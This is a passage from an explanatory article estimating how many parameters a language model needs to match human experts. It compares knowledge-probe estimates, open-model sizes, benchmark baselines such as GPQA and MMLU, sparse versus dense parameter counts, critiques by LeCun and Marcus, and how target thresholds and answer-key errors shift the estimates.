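| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–15.8) | 1.4 (0.2–8.0) | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

The revised paper estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters (1.1 to 11.2 trillion) and Claude Opus 4.8 has 0.24 trillion (0.07 to 0.75 trillion). The later Opus models decline to answer much more often, and the new scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the low estimate isn't good evidence that Opus 4.8 is a small model.

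Refusals can greatly lower these estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. If the newer model had stored as many facts as the older one, the 21.5-point drop would make it look about 22 times smaller than it was. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

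The largest estimates are also uncertain because only two sizes of open model, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, anchor the upper end of the line, so 4.7 trillion is an extrapolation. Li warns that this makes the true uncertainty wider than the 90% interval. The bands for GPT-5.5 are compatible with the usual guess of one to ten trillion, but they are too wide to support it much.

### Looking facts up

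Experts look up some of what they need, as when lawyers search for cases or doctors check doses. A model with access to a search engine or database can do the same. Lu and colleagues cited their estimate for Wikidata as a reason to use retrieval, in which a system finds relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. The facts are then stored on disk instead of in the model's parameters, and people can correct them without retraining the model.

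Retrieval can also save computation. A dense model with 10 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 operations to read a page of 1,000 tokens. A dense model with a trillion parameters needs as many to write ten tokens, whether or not the answer requires an obscure fact. The saving is smaller compared with a mixture-of-experts model.

If search had made stored facts unnecessary, developers might have stopped using parameters to store them. One commenter on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* expected this, because training on very obscure knowledge brings in little money, and was surprised it hadn't already happened. Li's data show no sign of it by June 2026, since newer open models recalled at least as much as older ones of the same size. This is only weak evidence that stored facts are worth the parameters they take up, because models absorb them as a by-product of training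 on general text and a developer would save little by keeping them out.

A better reply to the objection is that search helps only when a model detects that it lacks information. Li's test gives some idea of how often models do. When GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly on the three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98 to 99% of the time, compared with 3 to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. A model that almost never declines would probably rarely search. But training can evidently change this behaviour a lot, so a small model may be able to learn when to look something up. The test did not measure whether these models would then have searched well, or whether they also declined questions they could have answered.

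Longer reasoning does not replace storage or search. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, Li found that reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest in the middle tiers of difficulty, where a model may need several attempts to retrieve something it has stored, and disappeared in the hardest tier.

Some expert work also depends on facts that nobody thinks to look up. An editor who knows that a treaty dates from 1848 will notice when an article says 1858. A model without that fact has little reason to check the date, and checking every statement in a long document would be slow. Doctors also rely on remembered facts when they recognise a rare disease from an unusual combination of symptoms, although a search for the symptoms might find it too.

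### Which expert tasks the argument covers

A task needs many parameters for storage if it depends on specific facts that the model can't derive and that neither the prompt nor a search supplies. Examples include answering detailed questions from memory, recognising minor people and places, and noticing factual errors. Summarising a contract, translating a letter and answering questions about a supplied report need far fewer, because most of the specific facts are in the text. The model still has to know the language and the general principles of the field.

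Exams for experts fall in between. Li collected published scores on four tests and compared the tests by how closely scores tracked model size and how fast scores rose among models of the same size.

| Test | Open models compared | R² with size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, its harder successor | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
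| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year without any increase in model size. Recall improved so little over the same period that this should have been impossible if stored facts were what limited models on these questions. Some of the gain may come from training on similar questions, but most graduate-level science questions seem to depend more on well-known principles and good reasoning than on obscure facts. Only SimpleQA scores follow the same pattern as scores on Li's own test, and there are just ten of them.

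Li's line also gives an estimate of the size needed for a given level of recall. Reaching 90% on his test would take about 14 trillion parameters, but no human expert would score that high. Few people could name both the field of a computer scientist with 30 citations and one of their papers, and hardly any could also give the founding years of hundreds of obscure museums and sports clubs. A model that only had to match each expert in that expert's own field would need the facts that specialists remember, and nobody has counted those. If they amount to what is in textbooks, the measurements of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest somewhere between 7 and 280 billion parameters.

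## Trillion-parameter models against expert baselines

Since mid-2025, several developers have released models with between one and ten trillion parameters and published their weights (the parameter values), so anyone can check the sizes. The best of these models score higher than PhD-level scientists on a well-known science exam, but so does a model with 284 billion parameters, well below the guessed range.

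### Open models with published sizes

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active for each token. A year later, the company announced Kimi K3 on its Kimi site, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts (the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model), and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active parameter count as 104 billion.

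*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from DeepSeek, V4-Pro and the much smaller V4-Flash. Companies outside China followed later that year. The French company Mistral trained its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Amazon announced its first large open model, the 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo, on 1 December (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*).

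| Model | Announced | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – |
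| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4 × 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | 49 billion | – | – |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | – | – |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | – | – |

The compute column shows six times the active parameters times the training tokens. By this estimate, training V4-Pro took about half the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch estimated for GPT-4, although V4-Pro came out three years later and has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 also has 1.6 trillion. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report in The Information that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion.

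Newer open models are not always larger. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that V4.1-Flash had outperformed the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro in tests by several parties. V4-Pro had been in use for about five months when DeepSeek began sending its users to the smaller model until a new large one is ready.

A published parameter count can depend on which parameters are included. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 196 billion parameters in Engram, a memory that the model accesses sparsely, but the advertised figure of 552 billion excludes them. V4.1-Flash is about a third of V4-Pro's size without Engram and nearly half with it.

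The strongest closed models could also be in the guessed range, but their developers don't publish sizes. Press reports have put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at ten trillion parameters, the top of that range. Anthropic has not confirmed the figure, and nobody outside the company can check it. Sizes can be estimated from how well models know obscure facts, but those estimates are too uncertain to replace published figures.

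### What the experts scored

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other people who held or were studying for a PhD in the same field answered each one. The hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, chosen because these experts generally got them right and most skilled people from other fields got them wrong, even with web access and more than half an hour per question.

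The experts scored about 81% on Diamond, but that figure is inflated because the questions were chosen partly based on whether those same experts answered them correctly. OpenAI later recruited a separate group of people with PhDs, who scored about 70%. This is the fairer baseline, though neither figure measures how well the best specialist in each narrow topic would do.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, is closer to ordinary professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks from people in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks include writing a legal brief and preparing a financial spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI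 reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83%.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no comparable baseline because no panel of experts has sat the whole exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Any one person would fail most of the exam, since few people know both classical Syriac and algebraic geometry, while a team with a specialist for every question should get nearly all the valid questions right. An "expert-level" score could therefore be a few per cent or close to the maximum. The maximum is also uncertain, because the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence.

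*DeepSeek-V4* compares its larger model with others from spring 2026, all at high reasoning settings. The last column shows Elo ratings, like those used in chess, from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The ratings are based on a model's judgments of pairs of answers.

| | Total parameters | GPQA Diamond | HLE | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 70–81% | No baseline | Not rated |
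| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 88.1% | 34.8% | 1395 |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion | 90.5% | 36.4% | 1482 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 90.1% | 37.7% | 1554 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 91.3% | 40.0% | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 93.0% | 39.8% | 1674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 94.3% | 44.4% | 1314 |

All six models beat both groups of experts on GPQA Diamond. Among the open models, V4-Pro is 5.6 times the size of V4-Flash but scores only two points higher, and it scores slightly lower than the smaller Kimi K2.6. Among the closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on both exams but comes last on office work, so a single parameter count for "expert level" would leave out much of this variation between tasks even if Gemini's size were public.

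GDPval-AA rates only models, but its Elo ratings allow a rough comparison with people. V4-Pro is rated 120 points below GPT-5.4, so it should win about 33% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. V4-Flash should win about 17% against GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's comparisons, human professionals beat GPT-5.4 outright 17% of the time and tied some of the rest. V4-Pro therefore seems to do better than professionals, unless ties made up more than a third of OpenAI's comparisons, while V4-Flash is level with them or somewhat worse. On this reasoning, a model needs between 284 billion and 1.6 trillion total parameters to match professionals on such tasks. But GDPval-AA and OpenAI's comparisons use different judges and testing setups, and a model acting as judge may give high marks to a style of work that a professional would mark down.

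These models have since fallen behind newer ones. On its Kimi site, Moonshot reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further training, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release of the weights in November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. An open model of known size can evidently come close to the best closed ones on at least some tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did less well on Amazon's own software test, where it scored below Ergo. Shivam reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both beat Ergo on that test.

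### How much of the score comes from size

DeepSeek tested both V4 models with reasoning off and at its maximum setting, so we can compare the effect of size with that of reasoning.

| Test | Flash, no reasoning | Pro, no reasoning | Flash, maximum | Pro, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 72.9% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| HLE | 8.1% | 7.7% | 34.8% | 37.7% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 31.7% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
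| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 23.1% | 45.0% | 34.1% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 49.1% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 67.9% |

On GPQA, reasoning adds 17 points to either model, while the larger size adds about two. On HLE, the larger model outscores the smaller one only with reasoning. On factual recall, by contrast, the larger model scores 22 to 24 points higher than the smaller one, about twice what either gains from reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this gap to the larger model's capacity to retain knowledge. On command-line tasks, size and reasoning each add roughly ten points.

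A forecast based on GPQA would put the required size below 284 billion parameters. One based on SimpleQA would put it well above 1.6 trillion if the target were about 90%, though few experts could answer such a broad set of questions from memory. Both models came from the same developer and were trained on similar amounts of text, so the comparison is unusually well controlled, but it covers only two sizes.

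Better design may also replace some of the parameters used for recall. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, before any further training, the model's knowledge, reasoning and coding were comparable to V4-Pro's. This is hard to reconcile with Li's finding that recall at a given size has barely improved. Engram and the extra 12 trillion training tokens may each explain part of the result. So far, the only evidence for the claim comes from DeepSeek's own tests.

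### The kind of model the guesses assumed

The guesses of 2020 to 2023 were extrapolated from the scores of dense models with no training in reasoning. They were about a larger GPT-3 that would read a few examples and answer at once. V4-Pro is sparse, and after its main training run DeepSeek trained separate versions of it on mathematics, coding and other skills, then combined what they had learned in a single model. Comparing V4-Pro with the old guesses attributes the gains from its design and later training to its size.

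V4-Pro's base model, the version from before this later training, is a much closer match. DeepSeek tested it on several of the benchmarks Finnveden used. The last column scales scores so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, much as he did.

| Test | V4-Pro base model | People | V4-Pro, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 88.0% | 95.6% | 0.84 |
| WinoGrande | 81.5% | 94.0% | 0.63 |
| DROP | 88.7% | 96.4% | 0.89 |

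V4-Pro's base model scores lower on all three tests than the people it is compared with, who are ordinary careful readers or the researchers' own annotators. Gwern gave WinoGrande as an example of a benchmark that models would solve by ten trillion parameters. The base model has 1.6 trillion, and on WinoGrande it still picks the wrong meaning for a pronoun almost one time in five, which is worse than most adults. But it is roughly at expert level on exam questions, scoring 90.1% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% given for the average expert.

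Reasoning would probably raise all three scores, and DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples for HellaSwag and WinoGrande and only one for DROP. But the old guesses left out such help from later methods, so they have not yet been shown to be too high on their own terms.

Finnveden's revised curve reached a forecast average of 90% at 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about 50 times what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. No open model with published training figures was trained with close to that amount.

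### Total or active parameters

V4-Pro can store information in all 1.6 trillion of its parameters but uses about as much computation per token as a dense model with 49 billion, so an estimate made for dense models could reasonably apply to either number.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether we count total or active parameters. V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, but about 670 per active parameter, which would make it one of the most heavily overtrained models ever built.

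The 2022 loss formula gives some idea of which number is the better match. It was fitted to dense models, so a sparse model's size must first be converted to an equivalent dense size.

| V4-Pro treated as a dense model with | Loss above the floor (nats) | Average score on Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion parameters (active) | 0.162 | 0.82 |
| 280 billion parameters (geometric mean) | 0.119 | 0.86 |
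| 1.6 trillion parameters (total) | 0.096 | 0.89 |

The middle row uses the square root of total times active parameters, an informal rule among practitioners. The base model's average on the three tests above is 0.79, closest to the prediction from active parameters. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 also scored below Finnveden's curve on WinoGrande and DROP, and DeepSeek's training text differs from the text the formula is based on.

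The active parameter count understates a sparse model's effective size, because the extra expert subnetworks also lower the loss. Developers wouldn't pay for the memory to hold them otherwise. The total count overstates it, because a dense model of that size would apply every parameter to every token. Most of the old guesses were based on loss and compute, and for those the equivalent dense size is somewhere between the two counts, probably nearer the active one. For tasks that depend mainly on stored facts, the total is the better measure, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed.

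The guess of one to ten trillion total parameters seems to describe the leading open models fairly well. Kimi K2, V4-Pro, Mistral Large 4, Ergo and Kimi K3 are all in that range, and those with published GPQA scores beat the experts. But the guess looks too high as an estimate of what a model needs for exams, since V4-Flash beats the same experts with 284 billion parameters. It fits office work and factual recall better.

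The guess is too high by a factor of at least ten if only active parameters are counted. Kimi K3 has the most active parameters of the open models in the table, with 104 billion, and V4-Flash passes the GPQA baseline with 13 billion. Under the geometric mean, Kimi K3 is equivalent to a dense model with about 540 billion parameters and V4-Flash to one with about 60 billion, so all the open models are below a trillion. V4-Flash is below the guessed range under all three measures, so the conclusion about GPQA doesn't change.

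### Where the models still fall short

Developers of smaller models report the largest gaps in specialist science. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters that was the best or second-best open model on most tests of coding and multi-step office tasks. Its main weakness was expert-level science, as tested by HLE and by CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says its model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also claims that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but that figure depends on which tasks one counts.

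Size helps with this kind of work, though further training may help as much. Moonshot raised its model's score on a test of long programming jobs from 55.95% to 61.2% between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro without adding parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three extra weeks of training improved Mistral Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence. DeepSeek's October update of V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 to 42.6 on HLE, up from 36.8 to 39.1, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*, which does not explain the ranges.

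Long material remains difficult too. When DeepSeek gave V4-Pro questions about million-token collections of documents, the model answered 62% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 72%. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* argues that adding sparse experts does not help, because it increases the number of parameters but not a model's access to distant parts of a text. However, V4-Pro scored 1.5 points higher than V4-Flash at its maximum setting.

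Experts also have to be dependable. If a model completes 66% of jobs and its failures are independent, it will complete three in a row only 29% of the time. A professional with that record would not keep many clients, even if the successful jobs were excellent. A benchmark completion rate can therefore make a model look closer to an expert than it would look to a client who needs several jobs done.

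The October update of V4.1-Flash scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. The model answered 43% correctly on a test of factual knowledge, one of the best results for an open model. But it ranked among the worst for hallucination, because it tended to give a wrong answer when it should have declined.

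How often a model invents answers seems to depend more on its training than on its size. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the rate fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own test, but nobody had independently checked the company's results. K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, was much better at avoiding invented answers than all three closed models in its comparison, though each of them got more of the facts right.

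### The view that no size is enough

Some researchers think the whole question is mistaken, because language models lack something that more parameters can't supply. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks and spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the case partly with arithmetic. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still sound is then

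P = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. To write answers ten times as long with the same reliability, a model needs an e ten times smaller. If e fell with size as quickly as the size penalty in the 2022 formula, that would take about 870 times as many parameters. Expert work can be very long, so by this argument any affordable model will find some tasks too long to do reliably.

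Reasoning models often write down a wrong step, notice a contradiction and go back, which undermines the argument's assumption that a model can't recover from errors. DeepSeek's results are hard to explain without such corrections. On the February 2026 mathematics competition, V4-Flash scored 40.8% without reasoning, in a context of 8,000 tokens, and 94.8% at its maximum setting, with room for 384,000. If errors accumulated according to the formula, the longer answers should have been much worse. Mathematics may be unusually forgiving, though, because a model can test its own steps, while in a long legal negotiation it's harder to tell that a step was wrong.

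LeCun's other argument is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. At four bytes each, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens come to about the same amount, though a person would need more than 300,000 years to read them. The child still understands how objects fall, break and fit together better than a model that has only read about them. LeCun concludes that human-level intelligence requires systems that learn to predict the physical world, not larger models of text.

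This could be true without settling how large a model must be for most *language* tasks, because translating a contract or answering a chemistry exam requires little experience of falling objects. The argument is stronger for expert writing that draws on that experience, such as an engineer's report on why a bridge bearing failed. Several recent models, including V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, also take images as input, so they don't depend entirely on written descriptions. Still pictures, however, differ greatly from a child's experience of handling things.

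The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since long before GPT-3 that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. More parameters and more text raise the average score by increasing the number of familiar cases, but they don't give the model a general rule for unfamiliar ones. Professional work regularly includes unusual cases, and clients often pay experts specifically to handle them. A benchmark average could therefore approach 100% while the failures that matter most continue. Marcus attributes invented facts to the same fault, because a network has no explicit record of facts to check its answers against.

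The high scores on recent competition problems count against the strict version of this claim, since the February 2026 questions were new when contestants sat them, only about two months before DeepSeek released V4. Those questions may still resemble older problems in ways that help the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro invented fewer answers than Kimi K3 in Moonshot's tests. If that result holds up elsewhere, it suggests that training can reduce this symptom without a new kind of system.

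Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software that follows explicit rules, and some of the most impressive results come from such combinations. DeepSeek reports a perfect 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, for a setup in which V4 wrote formal proofs and a program called Lean checked every step. Believers in scale can cite this result because the model found the proofs, but so can Marcus, because the proofs were made reliable by Lean, which has no trained parameters.

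## How tasks, thresholds and curves move the estimate

Nearly everyone who has estimated the required size chose a target and a measure, extended a curve, and converted the result into parameters, so the main estimates are easy to compare. In the table, the 2020 laws come from Kaplan and colleagues, and the 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Estimate | Target | Measure | Curve | Scaling law | Parameters |
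|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Storing Wikipedia and textbooks | Bits per parameter | Constant capacity | None | 7–280 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Point where text prediction stops improving | Loss | Two crossing power laws | 2020 laws | 1 trillion |
| Lu and colleagues | Memorising Wikidata | Facts recalled | Straight line | None | 1 trillion |
| Finnveden, 2023 | 90% average on GPT-3's tests | Scores against loss | Sigmoid | 2022 formula | 2 trillion |
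| Gwern | Solving many of GPT-3's tests | Scores | By eye | None | 10 trillion |
| Barba | Human accuracy on GPT-3's tests | Scores | Trend lines | None | 15–20 trillion |
| Finnveden, 2020 | 90% average on GPT-3's tests | Scores against loss | Sigmoid | 2020 laws | 66 trillion |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | The brain's operations per second | None | Operations per parameter | 300 trillion |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Passing for a person over 21,000 tokens | Loss above the floor | Power law | 2022 formula | 4 × 10^15 |
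| Gwern | Half of GPT-3's loss | Loss | Power law | 2020 laws | 10^16 |
| The MATH paper | 40% on competition mathematics | Accuracy | Straight line | None | 10^35 |

Four of these estimates start from GPT-3's test scores, and they differ by a factor of 33 at most. The others are much further apart, mostly because they have different targets. The MATH forecast is an exception, since its target was modest and its enormous parameter count came from the curve.

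### Where expert baselines come from

The most quoted expert baseline, 89.8% on MMLU, is an estimate; no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, used 95th-percentile scores from the exams that supplied the questions where they could find them, and made educated guesses elsewhere. On the US medical licensing exam, for example, the 95th-percentile score is about 87%.

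The score that Hoffmann and colleagues attributed to the average expert describes someone near the top 5% of candidates in every subject. A typical qualified doctor would score lower on the medical questions. The 34.5% figure for ordinary people is the measured score of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most working professionals would presumably score in the wide gap between the two numbers.

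BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together in 2022, offers two ways to compare models with experts. The first is a scale on which 0 means poor performance, 100 means very good performance, and human experts should score close to 100. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), the best models averaged less than 20 when BIG-bench came out. The second is a comparison with a team of human raters, whom *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as relevant experts. The organisers reported both the average rater's score and the best rater's. Either score could reasonably serve as the threshold for matching experts, but the best rater's is harder to reach.

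### An average, a majority or every task

One model can score higher than another on average and still do worse at some tasks. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU overall, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that it did worse in four of the 57 subjects, including econometrics and formal logic, and no better in two others.

Whether GPT-4 matches people on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, also depends on the criterion. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on 17 of them. That is enough if the criterion is human-level results on most tasks, but not if it is human-level results on all of them.

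The estimate also depends on how scores are averaged across tasks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones and reported the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low scores. The best general-purpose model tested had an accuracy of 23.9% but a harmonic mean of 9.8%. For the best reasoning model, the figures were 54.2% and 44.8%. For example, a model that scores 95% on 22 tasks and 10% on the last has an ordinary average of 91%, which many forecasters would count as success, but a harmonic mean of only 69%.

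Different tasks can also require very different sizes. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that open models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. A forecaster who looked only at the MATH scores would conclude that 13 billion parameters are plenty.

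### Tests made from questions that models fail

Many tests contain only tasks that the models of the time could not do. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the makers of BIG-Bench Hard dropped every BIG-bench task on which the best model had beaten the average rater. They also dropped tasks with too few examples, no human baseline or no simple way to mark the answers. Models therefore started with no wins against the average rater on the 23 remaining tasks, whatever they could do on the rest of BIG-bench.

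Kazemi and colleagues filtered their tasks similarly, making each one harder until two reference models, both from Google, scored below 70%. In one of the original tasks, a model had to judge whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. Longer expressions didn't make the task harder, because the model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them, so the researchers added statements that code alone could not evaluate.

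This is a sensible way to build a test that separates strong models, but it makes the test a poor sample of language tasks. It leaves out the tasks that models already do well, so an estimate based on it will be too high for "most" tasks. The filter also selects for weaknesses that may have little to do with size. By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and Kazemi and colleagues listed several shortcuts that had made it easier than it looked. For instance, 13 of the 23 tasks offered at most five possible answers, and eight of those offered only two.

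### What a higher threshold costs

A worked example shows how much the target score matters. Suppose a model's score follows the S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 11)))

where x is the base-ten logarithm of the number of parameters. A model with 10^11 parameters scores 50%, and the slope of 1.5 means that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The last column multiplies the whole curve by 0.93, as if 7% of the questions had wrong answers in the key and no model could get them right.

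| Target score | Parameters, maximum of 100% | Parameters, maximum of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 90% | 2.9 trillion | 18.5 trillion |
| 95% | 9.2 trillion | Never reached |
| 99% | 116 trillion | Never reached |

Raising the target from 90% to 95% takes about three times as many parameters, and raising it to 99% takes about 40 times as many. If faulty questions limit the score to 93%, reaching 90% takes about six times as many parameters as it would without that limit.

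These factors depend on the slope. Finnveden's revised forecast rises only about half as steeply when training uses 20 tokens per parameter. At that slope, going from 90% to 95% takes ten times as many parameters, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 1,600 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues give slopes for more recent models. If the logarithm in their formula is natural, the slope is about 1.75 on the hardest MATH problems and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro. Extending the MMLU-Pro curve from 52% at 13 billion parameters gives 90% at about 1.2 trillion. But they write only "log", and if they mean base ten, reaching 90% would take more than 400 trillion parameters. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how strongly the estimate depends on the slope.

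The same curve also shows how much requiring success on every task raises the model size needed. Suppose MMLU's 57 subjects all have a slope of 1.5 but differ in difficulty, so that the size needed for a given score has a standard deviation of a factor of ten across subjects. The hardest subject would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the middle one.

| Requirement | Parameters |
|---|---|
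| 90% in at least half of the subjects | 3 trillion |
| An average of 90% | 9 trillion |
| 90% in every subject | 600 trillion |

The real spread is unknown, so the exact numbers mean little. But their order should hold whenever a few subjects are much harder than the rest, and this estimate only needs to cover most tasks.

### Errors in the answer key

MMLU contains many faulty questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of these were faulty. After weighting the results by subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty.

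The error rate varies by subject. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, many because the answer key was wrong. In college chemistry and logical fallacies, over 20% were. Some questions had lost an answer option when software copied them from their source, and others referred to an equation or a survey that the reader could not see. Many law questions depended on American law but did not specify it.

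A model that never matched the answer key on faulty questions could score at most about 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of them by guessing, it could score up to about 95%. The real limit is less clear, because Gema and colleagues found that models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in law and formal logic. They suggested that the models may have memorised the wrong answers.

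These errors bias the comparison with experts against models. The expert baseline comes largely from real exams, while models answer copies with errors introduced in copying. An expert who would get 89.8% of the valid questions right would score only about 84% to 86% on MMLU. Using 89.8% as the target would therefore inflate the required size up to fivefold on the curve above.

Removing the faulty questions also changed how models ranked. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to joint first as its score went from 57% to 93%. Some of the changes look suspicious, such as the fall in GPT-4's score on human sexuality from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could lower the score that much only if more than four-fifths of the questions were faulty. The two scores came from separate evaluations, so the fall probably has more to do with a difference in testing.

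### When top scores stop rising

The leading models' scores often bunch together near the top of a test. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses a measure of this from Akhtar and colleagues:

S = e^(−R²)

R is the scaled gap between the best score and a lower one, here the fifth best. S is 1 if the top five models are tied, 0.37 if R is 1, and 0.02 if R is 2. A high S means that the test no longer separates the leading models.

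Majumdar applied the measure to tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. On mathematics tests with a high S, the best scores were nearly perfect. Most writing tests also had a high S, but their best scores were well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two older question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, had also levelled off well below the maximum.

Majumdar explains this with a limit that no model can exceed, however large it is:

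R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If the output carries 10 bits of uncertainty and the prompt removes 8 of them, R* is 0.8. R* is 1 for a fully specified proof and much lower for a short story, because the prompt does not determine which story a particular reader will like best. More context can raise this limit, as when a lawyer tells the model which country's law applies, but some differences of taste will remain.

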